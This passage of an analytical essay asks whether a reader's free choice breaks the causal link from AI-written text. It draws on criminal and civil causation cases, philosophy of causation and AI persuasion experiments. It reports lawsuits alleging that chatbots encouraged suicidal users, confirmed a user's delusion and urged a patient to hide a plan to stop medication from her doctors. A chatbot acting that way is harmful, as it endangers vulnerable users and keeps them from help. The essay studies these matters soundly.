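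*Wallace* (2018) is an even harder case for the formula. Berlinah Wallace threw acid over her former lover while he slept, meaning to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would want him. The burns never healed properly, and he lived in constant pain and needed full-time nursing. More than a year later, after doctors had ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where the law permits it under certain conditions. Doctors there granted his request after confirming that he was of sound mind and that the request was voluntary and well considered.

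Few decisions could be more deliberate or better informed than the decision of Wallace's victim to die, and the doctors' decision was deliberate too. The trial judge therefore ruled that there was no case of murder to answer. The Court of Appeal disagreed and said the jury should ask whether, at the time of the attack, it was reasonably foreseeable that the victim would take his own life because of his injuries. The jury convicted Wallace of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, but not of murder. Du Bois-Pedain thinks the chain of causation was plainly intact, because Wallace had created the situation that made her victim want to die, and he had held out for as long as there was hope. She draws here on Feinberg's idea that one person's voluntary act can belong partly to another. She also thinks the court's question gave the jury little help, so asking whether a decision was foreseeable,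 rather than whether it was voluntary, does not make every case easy.

*Field* (2021) concerned what counts as an "informed" decision. Ben Field stood to inherit from an older man and had secretly drugged him for months to make him believe he was losing his mind. One evening Field encouraged the man to drink a lot of whisky, and the man died. The trial judge told the jury that it could treat Field's giving him the whisky as a cause of death unless the man knew that Field meant it to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, comparing the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

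Du Bois-Pedain objects that the swimmer is mistaken about the danger of the swim, but the drinker knew exactly what he was drinking and how strong it was. He would no doubt have refused had he known that Field wanted him dead. She agrees that Field was responsible, but thinks the court reached that conclusion by stretching "uninformed" to cover ignorance of someone else's motives. This would have a strange result for chatbots, because whether a donor made an informed decision would depend on whether the model that wrote to her had a hidden purpose. We would have to know the model's purpose before we could apply premise 2.

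Civil courts face the same problem when they award damages. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory machine had badly injured Thomas Corr through his employer's fault. He became severely depressed and killed himself nearly six years later. When his widow claimed damages for his death, the employer argued that the suicide was a new intervening act. Lord Bingham, who had given the leading speech in *Kennedy*, explained that the doctrine exists because it is unfair to make a defendant pay for damage that someone else caused, for example by a voluntary, informed decision as an adult of sound mind. Corr's illness had impaired his capacity to choose, so his suicide was not such a decision, and his widow won.

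This fits the formula better than *Wallace* does, but not fully. Corr knew what he was doing and what would follow. Several judges thought that he retained some capacity to choose, and that a court might reduce the damages in such cases to reflect it. A rule under which a voluntary act either breaks the chain of causation or leaves it intact has no obvious place for a partly free choice.

### What courts ask instead

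Foreseeability explains many of these results. According to du Bois-Pedain, courts came to care about foreseeability because the possibility of a harm that a person could not have foreseen gave him no reason to act differently, so it seems unfair to hold him responsible for it. The test concerns what the earlier actor could anticipate, and another person's free decision can be easy to anticipate. A charity that sends a good appeal to ten thousand people can be confident that some will give, although each is free to refuse.

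Foreseeability does not explain everything, since Kennedy could hardly have said that Bosque's death was unforeseeable when he had warned Bosque about it minutes earlier. Courts will also sometimes hold a person responsible for a result that nobody could have foreseen, if he intended it. Lawyers say that "intended consequences are never too remote". The classic example is *Michael* (1840), in which a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse poison, pretending that it was medicine. The nurse put it aside unused, and later the nurse's small son gave it to the baby. The court held the mother guilty of murder, although she could not have planned what the nurse or the boy did.

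Du Bois-Pedain argues that intention makes up for such an unlikely route because a person who sets out to produce a forbidden result already has enough reason not to act. She has tried to bring the result about and has succeeded, even if she needed luck. Even Williams, who insisted on autonomy, thought that an unforeseeable twist should never let off people with bad intentions. He was not wholly consistent, though, because he wrote in his textbook that a poisoner would not be guilty of murder if the victim choked on the pill. A reviewer answered with a case in which a man who kicked his victim with intent to kill was guilty even though the victim died by choking on a doctor's brandy.

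The principle has limits. A nephew who suggests a cruise in the hope that his rich uncle's ship will sink has not murdered him if it does, because recommending a holiday is not a realistic part of any plan to kill. Du Bois-Pedain also confines her justification to results that the criminal law forbids, because the prohibition is what gives a person a reason not to try to bring them about. The law does not forbid raising money for eye operations, so her reasoning does not directly apply to the charity appeal. The principle still poses a problem for premise 2, but a court can use it only once it knows what the first actor intended.

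### Superseding cause and encouragement by phone

American courts call a later act a *superseding cause* if it relieves the earlier actor of liability. Many later acts contribute to a harm without doing so. Courts usually ask whether the later act was foreseeable, or a normal response to the situation the defendant created. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of American law, another person's act does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a jailer who carelessly leaves a prisoner able to attack his cellmate cannot avoid liability by arguing that the prisoner chose to attack.

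American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. They made exceptions when the defendant had caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse, or when the defendant had a special duty to keep the person safe, as a hospital or prison may have. These exceptions now matter to the families suing chatbot companies.

The best-known American case about words alone is the Massachusetts case *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Conrad Roy was eighteen and had suffered from depression for years. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, who was seventeen and lived in another town, had urged him in many text messages to carry out his plan to kill himself. In July 2014 he began an attempt but stopped. She told him over the phone to go back, and he did. She did not call for help, and he died. A judge sitting without a jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the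 state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

The trial judge based the conviction on Carter's instruction to go back, not on the text messages. He thought that Roy had interrupted the chain of events himself when he broke off the attempt, and that the instruction then caused his death. The highest court agreed that the evidence supported this, because Carter had overcome the will of a vulnerable person when he was afraid to continue. In an earlier ruling in the same case, it had distinguished her conduct from that of someone who comforts or supports a terminally ill, mature adult who has decided to die.

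The court accepted that a free choice would have protected Carter, but found that Roy's choice was not free. A critic may object that this stretches the meaning of "not free", since Carter had made no threat, she was miles away, and Roy could have put down the phone. The German criminal lawyer Stuckenberg, whom du Bois-Pedain quotes, complains that "voluntariness" is equivocal and "easily stretched too far". If courts call a choice involuntary whenever they think the earlier speaker deserves blame, involuntariness no longer explains their verdicts. But Carter knew how fragile Roy was, he trusted her, and she spoke when he was wavering. These facts seem relevant to how free he was.

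### *Garcia* and the design of the app

Families have since brought dozens of suits over chatbot conversations that ended in death or other harm. The defendants are companies and their executives, and the earlier act at issue is usually the design and release of a product. These suits concern the companies' liability and don't settle what a model wants, since a company can be negligent in releasing a model that wants nothing. They are useful here because the parties have to say how they think a user's decision affects the causal chain.

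Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, in a federal court in Florida. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot playing a fictional character on the app Character.AI. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Tech Justice Law, which represents her, summarises the complaint as saying that his suicide was the "predictable result" of the defendants' conduct after months of manipulation by the app's characters. This is a claim that the suicide was foreseeable. The alleged manipulation and Sewell's age also suggest that his choice was not free.

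In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the defendants' request to dismiss the case, letting the claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability proceed, as MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports. She wrote that by releasing the app to the public the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. But she dismissed the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because their alleged conduct was not outrageous enough. The case therefore proceeded on what the companies should have foreseen, without any finding that they intended harm.

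Judge Conway also held that the app counted as a product where the claims arose from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under this approach, the earlier act is the design of the app rather than the chatbot's words. A court could find that the design caused a death without deciding whether any particular message persuaded the boy to act, so a verdict for the family would have been only indirect evidence against premise 2.

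The ruling did not establish that the app caused anything, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). As Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out, the court never reached the merits, and companies in later cases can still dispute causation.

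### *Raine* and the company's account of the cause

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about suicidal thoughts. He killed himself in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. His parents say that ChatGPT validated his most destructive thoughts, encouraged him to act on them and helped him do it. OpenAI has disputed this at length.

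OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of its reasons. Raine had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts in the several years before he used it, and the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI added that, to the extent that anything could count as the cause, the harm came from, among other things, his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. Its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* also quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

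These defences rest on different claims about causation. His earlier suicidal thoughts bear on dependence, meaning whether he would have died, or been as likely to die, without the chatbot. The misuse defence attributes the death to his own conduct. The two are in some tension. The more severe his illness was before he met the chatbot, the less his death may have depended on it, but the harder it is to describe his last decision as the free choice of a responsible person. A sixteen-year-old with years of suicidal thoughts is very different from the "fully-informed and responsible adult" of *Kennedy*.

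The 100 referrals also make it hard to claim that his use was unforeseeable, because his danger was no surprise once the system had directed him to help that often. OpenAI could reply that it built in the referrals because it foresaw that troubled people in general would talk to ChatGPT, but that it could not foresee that this user would go on as he did. Whether a court accepts that reply will depend on how specific the foreseen harm has to be, which judges have a lot of latitude to decide.

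OpenAI says in its filing that Raine's misuse caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". The words "in part" matter because California courts can divide fault between parties by percentage, so a jury could find that both ChatGPT and other factors contributed to the death. The argument could therefore help OpenAI even if Raine's decision did not completely break the chain of causation, although the company would gain most if it did.

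### Which users made a free and informed choice

In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that *Raine* be handled together with other state-court suits against OpenAI, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) groups them as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The group included 33 suits by the start of December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The main legal dispute so far is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families say, or a service, as OpenAI says, because strict product liability applies only to products. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a user's own decision broke the chain of causation.

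When a court takes up that question, different plaintiffs will have to dispute different conditions of voluntariness. For the youngest users, the obvious condition to dispute is capacity. Mathias Habib was fifteen when he died in April 2026, and his family's complaint alleges that developing minds are not equipped to handle the platform, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). But The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that three of the five people whose deaths figured in the original request for coordination were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Their families cannot rely on age and will have to point to illness, manipulation or false beliefs.

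Plaintiffs in four of the early suits also invoke a California statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. Roughly like Williams's accomplice rules for other wrongs, the statute lets the state punish a person who encourages a suicide without having to claim that the person caused the death. It is less helpful in a civil suit, where a breach can serve as proof of negligence but the family must still show that the negligence caused the death.

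A different problem arises when the person who acts is delusional. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to stop the federal case as a duplicate of the state case, and in April 2026 he refused. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death "is not necessarily coextensive with" whether it did so in a way that caused his.

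He did not decide either question, but he was right to separate them. A false belief that one's mother is an assassin bears directly on a decision to kill her, and under Hart and Honoré's theory it would make that decision uninformed. It is less clear which false belief bore on Soelberg's decision to kill himself. His lawyers might do better to argue that he was too ill to choose freely. The same months of conversation could have left one decision uninformed and the other unfree, or affected only one of them. To settle whether the chatbot's influence still counts as a cause after an intervening choice, we have to specify the choice and the outcome.

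The Bowen Wan case is a dispute about information. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up the schedule she followed and urged her not to tell her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model involved was no longer available, but it had not answered in court when the suit became public in October.

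On the reported facts, nobody forced her, and she had weeks to think. If she understood the risk, her decision is the kind that *Kennedy* protects. If the chatbot led her to believe the plan was safe, she was an adult of sound mind who acted on a mistake, and her decision was not informed. The allegation that it told her to keep the plan from her doctors matters to causation because they were the people most likely to correct her.

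### Crimes against other people

Whether the shooter acted freely is not usually the main dispute in suits over mass shootings. Families of people killed or injured in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI over the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. The company told the court that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also said that it could not have known what the suspect was planning. This second argument resembles Hart and Honoré's test for opportunities, since both depend on what people can expect others to do. The families have amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended versions as well.

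The suits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, depend even less on what a chatbot wrote. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the shooter's first ChatGPT account for conversations about armed violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in 41 suits say OpenAI should have told the police. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold.

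If OpenAI had a duty to warn, it could hardly argue in its defense that the shooter acted freely, because such a duty is meant to protect people from what someone may freely decide to do. This is the Restatement's principle about the hazard that makes conduct negligent. OpenAI's lawyers have therefore disputed the duty itself. They argue that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, the kind of professional who has a duty under California law to protect third parties. They also say that the shooter's use of ChatGPT fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

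## Influence as a matter of degree

Premise 2 rules out asking how much a fundraising letter contributed to a gift, because it implies that a person who prompts a free and informed decision brings about none of what follows. On the rival view, one person can cause another's voluntary act, and the connection is stronger in some cases than in others. A jury has to convict or acquit even if its members think the victim's last decision was partly his own doing and partly the defendant's, but nobody has to reach a verdict on the letter, so we can judge its influence by degree.

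### Easy and hard triggers

Joel Feinberg defended a view of this kind in "Causing Voluntary Actions", an early discussion of Hart and Honoré's book. He thought people commonly set off one another's actions, and he compared this to pulling a trigger. If a slight, everyday stimulus is enough to set someone off, like a trigger that needs only a touch, most of the explanation of what he does lies in his "own complicated self", and we readily call the act his alone. *Novus Actus and Beyond* states the converse for a stiff trigger. If it took a very strong stimulus to get him to do something he would otherwise have resisted or never considered, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied the stimulus. Du Bois-Pedain finds the stiffest trigger imaginable in *Wallace*, where the victim asked to die only after doctors had ruled out any improvement.

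Suppose Anna gives to the eye charity every December and already has its donation page open when the appeal arrives. She reads it and gives twenty pounds. Bill has never given to a charity and thinks that most of them waste money. He argues with a chatbot for an hour, it answers each of his objections truthfully, and he then gives twenty pounds too. Both decide freely and know the facts, so premise 2 applies equally to both. On Feinberg's view, however, Bill's gift is partly attributable to the chatbot, while Anna's is almost entirely attributable to Anna herself.

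Feinberg also proposed a principle to replace Hart and Honoré's rule about voluntary acts. The more expectable a person's behaviour is, "whether voluntary or not", the less likely it is to break the causal connection. He did not define "expectable", but du Bois-Pedain gathers from his examples that it covers two kinds of behaviour. The first is the sort of thing that people do. The second may be highly unusual, but the earlier actor expected it because of something he knew about the person. In Feinberg's example of the second kind, Mr Blue wants to die and knows that Mr Firmview is determined to shoot anyone who says a certain thing to him, so Mr Blue says it and Mr Firmview shoots him.

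The principle and the trigger seem to conflict here, but I think the conflict is only apparent. Anna's gift was much more expectable than Bill's, so by the principle her decision is less likely to break the connection with the text. But her trigger was the easier one, which makes the gift more her own. These are compatible because the principle applies only when there is a connection to break, and if Anna would have given that evening anyway, her gift did not depend on the appeal. Whether Bill's gift was expectable depends on what the expectation is based on, since his friends would never have predicted it but someone who had followed the whole conversation might have. So we need Lipton's comparison between the gift's likelihood with the text and without it, because the word "expectable" doesn't distinguish the two.

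Du Bois-Pedain adds an exception for someone who knowingly exploits another person's weakness, who can't excuse himself by saying that the person took little to trigger. She suggests limiting the exception to outcomes he directly intends, so it wouldn't cover a woman who leaves her boyfriend despite his credible threat to kill himself if she does. The exception may be fair, but it has the same problem as the ruling in *Field*, since we can't apply it to a model without already knowing what the model was aiming for.

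Feinberg's approach does not always favour tracing an outcome back to the earlier actor. Du Bois-Pedain concedes that it casts doubt on *Blaue*, because the stabbed woman's refusal of blood depended so heavily on her own religious beliefs. A chatbot's remark that sets off a reader's long-standing obsession would likewise count as only a minor influence.

### Moore's objection to a special break

Someone who accepts that influence varies could still hold that a free choice differs in kind from everything else in a causal chain. The legal philosopher Michael Moore objects that it is hard to find anything in the world that corresponds to this difference. Choices are events with causes, including what people have read and heard. If the appeal was one of the causes of the donor's decision, and the decision caused the payment, it is hard to see what could have stopped the appeal from being a cause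 of the payment.

A choice could start a new causal chain if it had no causes itself. Libertarians about free will believe something like this, that earlier events do not determine our free choices. But this is a large and disputed doctrine to adopt just to justify a rule about intervening acts. Du Bois-Pedain cites a 1958 article by P. K. Ryu, who traced the rule to a nineteenth-century idea of free will, derived from Kant, that a voluntary action always starts a new chain and is never the effect of an old one. Ryu reported that practically all German writers had abandoned the idea, and found it hard to explain why English and American courts had not.

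Libertarianism about free will might not be enough to protect premise 2. Even if nothing settles in advance whether a particular reader will donate, a good appeal may raise the chance that she does. The libertarian would have to add that raising the chance of a free act is never a way of bringing about its results, which just restates premise 2.

The defender could better reply by questioning whether causes of causes are always causes. Philosophers call this property transitivity, and several reject it, including James Woodward, whose account I come to next. If transitivity sometimes fails, the appeal could cause the decision and the decision could cause the payment without the appeal causing the payment. But the defender would need it to fail at every free decision. We also don't need to rely on transitivity, because we can check directly whether more payments arrive when the appeal goes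 out.

### Why choices seem to weaken causal links

If choices have no special power to end causal chains, as Moore argues, we still need to explain why it seems so natural to say that the donor, and not the appeal, brought in the money. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, offers an explanation that doesn't require choices to be uncaused.

Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. The shattering depends on the impact, because without it the bottle would have stayed whole. The impact would still have shattered the bottle a moment later, on a colder day, or with the bottle a few feet to the right. Now suppose that Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The shattering depends on the scratch too, but this dependence would vanish if Billy had made no promise or had stayed at home.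 Woodward calls a causal relation *sensitive* if it would fail under modest changes in the circumstances, and *insensitive* if it would survive them. In the terms used here, an insensitive relation has high *stability*.

Woodward takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter gets one person a job, which sends the next candidate to a different job, and so on, until people marry who would otherwise never have met. Their descendants would not have existed without the letter, so their deaths depend on it too. Yet Woodward reports that every audience laughed when he told them that the letter had caused a death. The connection would have disappeared if somebody's great-grandfather had left a bar a little earlier one evening, whereas a shot through the heart at close range kills in almost any circumstances.

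Each case involves two conditional statements. The first is that the effect would follow if the cause occurred, and the second is that the effect would not follow if the cause did not occur. Woodward argues that the stability of the first matters more to our judgments. The second is quite stable for Lewis's letter, since in most situations without the letter the great-grandchild never exists. The claim about the letter still sounds absurd because the first statement is so unstable.

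Human decisions matter here because we give special weight to the ways people might have chosen differently. In a case Woodward takes from Ned Hall, Suzy is a pilot on a bombing mission, and Billy shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have shot her down. Her bombing depends on what Billy did, but many people hesitate to say he caused it. She could have changed her mind about the mission, and the enemy could have decided not to attack. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl suggested that the hesitation would fade if automatic drones replaced Suzy and the enemy. Woodward thinks this is probably right, though he offers it as a prediction about people's judgments, not as a finding.

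In the charity example, the link from the appeal to the donor's decision is more fragile than the link from her decision to the payment. She might plausibly have been tired, opened a large gas bill that morning, or read another charity's appeal first, and in any of these cases she might not have given. But once she has decided to give, the payment is quite secure, because if her card fails she will probably try another. Summers reports evidence that people judge intentional actions to be more robust in this way. So it isn't surprising that when we trace the money backwards, we tend to stop at her decision, beyond which the connection is weaker.

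The number of steps between a cause and its effect does not by itself determine how much influence the cause has. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes only when the sugar lactose is present. Lactose acts indirectly, by disabling a protein that would otherwise block the genes for these enzymes, but geneticists still say that lactose controls them. This relationship holds in most of the conditions the bacterium is likely to meet.

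On this account, an intervening choice weakens a causal link only to the extent that it makes the link less stable, and not every free choice does that. Someone might ask a chatbot which of two trains reaches Leeds first, and take the one it names. He understands the question and is free to take the other train, but he would have followed the answer whatever his mood, the day of the week or the weight of his suitcase. His decision is as free as the donor's, but the text's influence over it is far more stable, and Premise 2 cannot account for that difference.

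Persuasion may also be more stable in conversation than by letter. Woodward discusses a similar contrast in genetics. If adults mistreat red-haired children and the children's test scores suffer as a result, the scores depend on the genes for red hair, but only as long as the mistreatment lasts. In an example of Ned Block's, a child with a genetic gift for music seeks out lessons and concerts and becomes more musical still. This link between genes and ability is more stable because the child will find music in many different surroundings. Whether a printed appeal succeeds depends on the doubts its reader happens to have. A chatbot that can answer a doubt about waste, and then one about whether operations last, could persuade the same reader across a wider range of moods and opinions.

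It is hard to decide which changes in the circumstances should count. A steel barrier in front of the bottle would also have stopped the rock from breaking it, but we don't think this makes the throw any less a cause. Woodward says that we tend to treat adding something new as a bigger departure from reality than removing something that was there, and that different sciences care about different changes. He admits that human interests affect these judgments. He proposes naming the changes and then asking whether the dependence would still hold under them. For example, we might find that an appeal works regardless of the weather or the reader's politics, but fails if she has just lost her job. People can agree on this even if they disagree about whether the appeal "really" causes donations.

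He is careful not to say that sensitive relations fail to be causal. His account explains why some readers will refuse to call them causal, while others will call them causal but uninformative. So it doesn't directly support premise 2, but it suggests why the premise is tempting, and why it is most tempting in cases like the charity appeal, where most readers do nothing.

### A letter that fails with 95% of its readers

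A hypothetical example shows how weak and strong influence can coexist. A charity has a list of 20,000 people. It sends a letter written by a language model to a randomly chosen half of them and sends the other half nothing. Over the next month, 5% of the people who were sent the letter donate (500 people), compared with 2% of those who were not (200 people).

Of the people who received the letter, 95% did not give, so the sensible prediction for any one recipient is that she will not give. This does not show that the letter has little power over anyone, or that the few who gave must have been the kind of people who give.

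But we can also start from the 500 donors and ask how many of them would have given without the letter. Because chance alone decided who received it, the two groups should be alike in generosity, income and everything else, so about 2% of the recipients would have given anyway. At most 200 of the 500 donors can have come from that 2%. The other 300, at least, gave only because they received the letter:

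(0.05 − 0.02) / 0.05 = 0.6, or 60%.

This is a minimum because a few regular donors may have found the letter cloying and kept their money. For the total to reach 5%, the letter must have won over another person for each regular donor it put off. The table shows how this changes the figures per 100 recipients.

| | The letter puts nobody off | It puts off 1 in 100 | It puts off 2 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
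| Would give with or without it | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Give only because of it | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Would have given, but the letter puts them off | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Give in neither case | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| Share of actual donors who needed the letter | 60% | 80% | 100% |

All three columns fit the results equally well, because in this kind of experiment we never observe the same person both with and without the letter. If we assume that the letter deterred nobody, the share is exactly 60%. Without that assumption, it is between 60% and 100%.

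The calculation also assumes that people were assigned to the groups at random. If the charity had sent the letter to its most loyal supporters, they might have given more often anyway. For the same reason, the charity has to compare everyone who was due to get the letter, not just those who opened it, with everyone who was not, since people who open charity mail are probably keener than average. The groups must also be large enough for the rates to be reliable. With 200 people in each, the same percentages would mean 4 donors against 10, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Finally, the letter must not affect people who did not receive it. If recipients passed it on to friends in the other group, some of the 2% who gave in that group would have done so because of the letter, and the calculation would understate its effect.

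The one-month limit also matters, because some of the 300 might have given in the spring anyway, in which case the letter changed only when the charity got their money. The minimum also depends on the comparison, which here is with sending no letter at all. If the charity would otherwise have sent a letter written by its own staff, and that letter would have persuaded 4%, the minimum falls to (0.05 − 0.04) / 0.05, or 20%. The 20% measures how much depended on using the model's letter instead of the staff's, which is what a charity needs to know when deciding whether to pay for the model. The 60% is the relevant figure for somebody asking whether the appeal made any difference to the donors.

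None of the 300 gifts would have happened without the letter, and none would have happened without the donor's decision. In that sense, each gift depended entirely on the letter and also entirely on the decision, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that the letter deserves 60% of the credit. A Californian jury that assigns percentages of fault is dividing up responsibility, not measuring this kind of dependence.

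We also can't tell from the experiment which donors needed the letter. A woman who gave might be one of the 300 or one of the 200, and she may not know which herself. People are often sure they would have done something anyway.

In Woodward's terms, the letter's connection with any one gift is sensitive, because a small change in the reader's day might have undone it. Its connection with the total is less sensitive. If the recipients decide independently, each with a 5% chance of giving, 10,000 letters will almost always produce between about 435 and 565 donors, while 10,000 people without letters will almost always produce between about 160 and 240. Individual changes of mind hardly affect the total, since one person's gas bill is offset by another's tax refund. Woodward similarly notes that the bottle's breaking in some way is less sensitive than its breaking in exactly this pattern. A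 scandal at the charity could still ruin the whole appeal, because it would affect every reader at once. Short of that, thousands of free decisions can add up to a result about as dependable as many mechanical ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each decision breaks the causal connection between the text and what follows.

### Experiments on causal judgement

The figures describe dependence and don't change with people's opinions of them. Much of Premise 2's appeal comes from how people talk about causes, which is the subject of the experiments Summers uses. In these experiments, volunteers typically read a short story and rate the causes in it.

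McClure and colleagues (2007) tested the example of the fire in the bracken experimentally. Volunteers rated a person who fanned the flames as a more important cause than wind that did the same, as Hart and Honoré had expected. They also rated a person who started the fire as a more important cause than lightning that started it. So people give extra weight to human acts at the beginning of a causal chain as well as at the end.

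Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) studied chains of events in stories about cars, trains and an avalanche. When all the events were physical, people tended to pick the most recent one as the cause. When the earlier event was a human action, they traced the outcome back through the later event to the person. Summers notes that people still prefer voluntary causes when the voluntary and physical causes make the outcome equally probable. These stories do not show how people treat a choice that follows someone else's words, because the event in between was not another person's decision.

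Lagnado and Channon (2008) varied both the kind of event and its place in a chain that led to harm. People rated intentional actions as more causal than accidents or physical events, and later events as more causal than earlier ones. In a second experiment, they also rated actions as more causal when the harm was easier to foresee. A reader's deliberate decision is intentional and comes after the text that prompted it, so the first two findings suggest people would rate the decision as more causal than the text. But premise 2 requires denying that the text is a cause at all, not just rating it lower.

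Phillips and Shaw (2015) come closest to the case of one person working through another. They used stories in which someone does wrong in a situation that a third party has created, and varied whether the third party had intended the wrong act. People blamed the person who acted less when the third party had intended it, and this reduction was associated with a change in their view of what the third party had caused. The effect appeared only when the act matched what the third party had intended. This poses a difficulty for premise 2, because the person in the middle makes the same choice either way. It also makes people's judgments of what a model caused less useful as evidence of its goals, since those judgments depend partly on the goals people already attribute to it.

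In one experiment, people do seem to deny that a necessary factor was a cause. In a story by Knobe and Fraser, a university receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. Both groups usually take them anyway. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Volunteers rated how far each person had caused the problem, from −3 for "not at all" to +3 for "fully". The professor averaged 2.2 and the assistant −1.2, although they had done the same thing.

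The scale's midpoint was labelled "somewhat", so the assistant's score of −1.2 lies between "somewhat" and "not at all" and gives a defender of premise 2 less support than it might seem to. The score also can't be due to a later free choice, because the two took their pens together and only one of them broke a rule. Summers concludes that Hart and Honoré's principle about abnormality has to cover doing what people ought not to do as well as doing what they don't usually do.

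Psychologists disagree about why rule-breaking has this effect. One explanation is that when someone breaks a rule, we can more easily imagine them keeping it, so we notice the difference their act made. The other is that we blame the person first and then call them the cause. In 2018, Summers thought it was too early to choose between these explanations.

Researchers had studied the principle about voluntary acts less. The evidence tended to support Hart and Honoré's requirement that the act be informed. Nobody had tested the requirement that it be free, for instance by putting the person in the story under pressure or a duty. Findings conflicted on whether the person must intend the actual result, and Hart and Honoré had changed their minds about this between their first and second editions.

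If the explanation in terms of blame is even partly right, ordinary talk about what chatbots cause will be a poor measure of their influence. Suppose the same model writes two truthful letters, one for the eye charity and one for a legal campaign that most people find repugnant. Each letter raises the share of readers who give from 2% to 5%, so at least 60% of the donors in each case would not have given without it. Many people would probably still say that the second letter caused the donations, while the first only gave generous people an opportunity to donate.

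## How much AI-written text changes what readers decide

The 2% and 5% rates were invented, but since late 2024 researchers have run many real trials of the same form. They randomly assign people to talk either with a model that argues for something or with one that chats about a neutral topic, then compare what the two groups think or do. Kobi Hackenburg, who works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was a lead author of three of the largest studies.

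### Debaters, canvassers and a model

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner, and rated it again. The partner was either a commercial model or a person, and nobody told the participants which. A control group discussed a non-political topic with a model.

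The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who chose their issues, researched them in advance, and could win bonuses of £1,000. Over the first two experiments, the models moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points more than the neutral chat did. The debaters moved it 6.0 points less than the models, and still 4.1 points less after using a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. The third experiment used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations of this kind at work. They moved opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the models.

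The fourth experiment measured an action. After the conversation, 2,888 people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the model, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it by 21.3 pence. By that estimate, the 1,528 people who talked with the model gave about £325 more in total than they would have after the neutral chat. They could have kept the whole bonus, and they could end the conversation after two turns. But the researchers were paying them to take part, and giving away some of a £1 bonus is easier than giving away £20 of one's own money.

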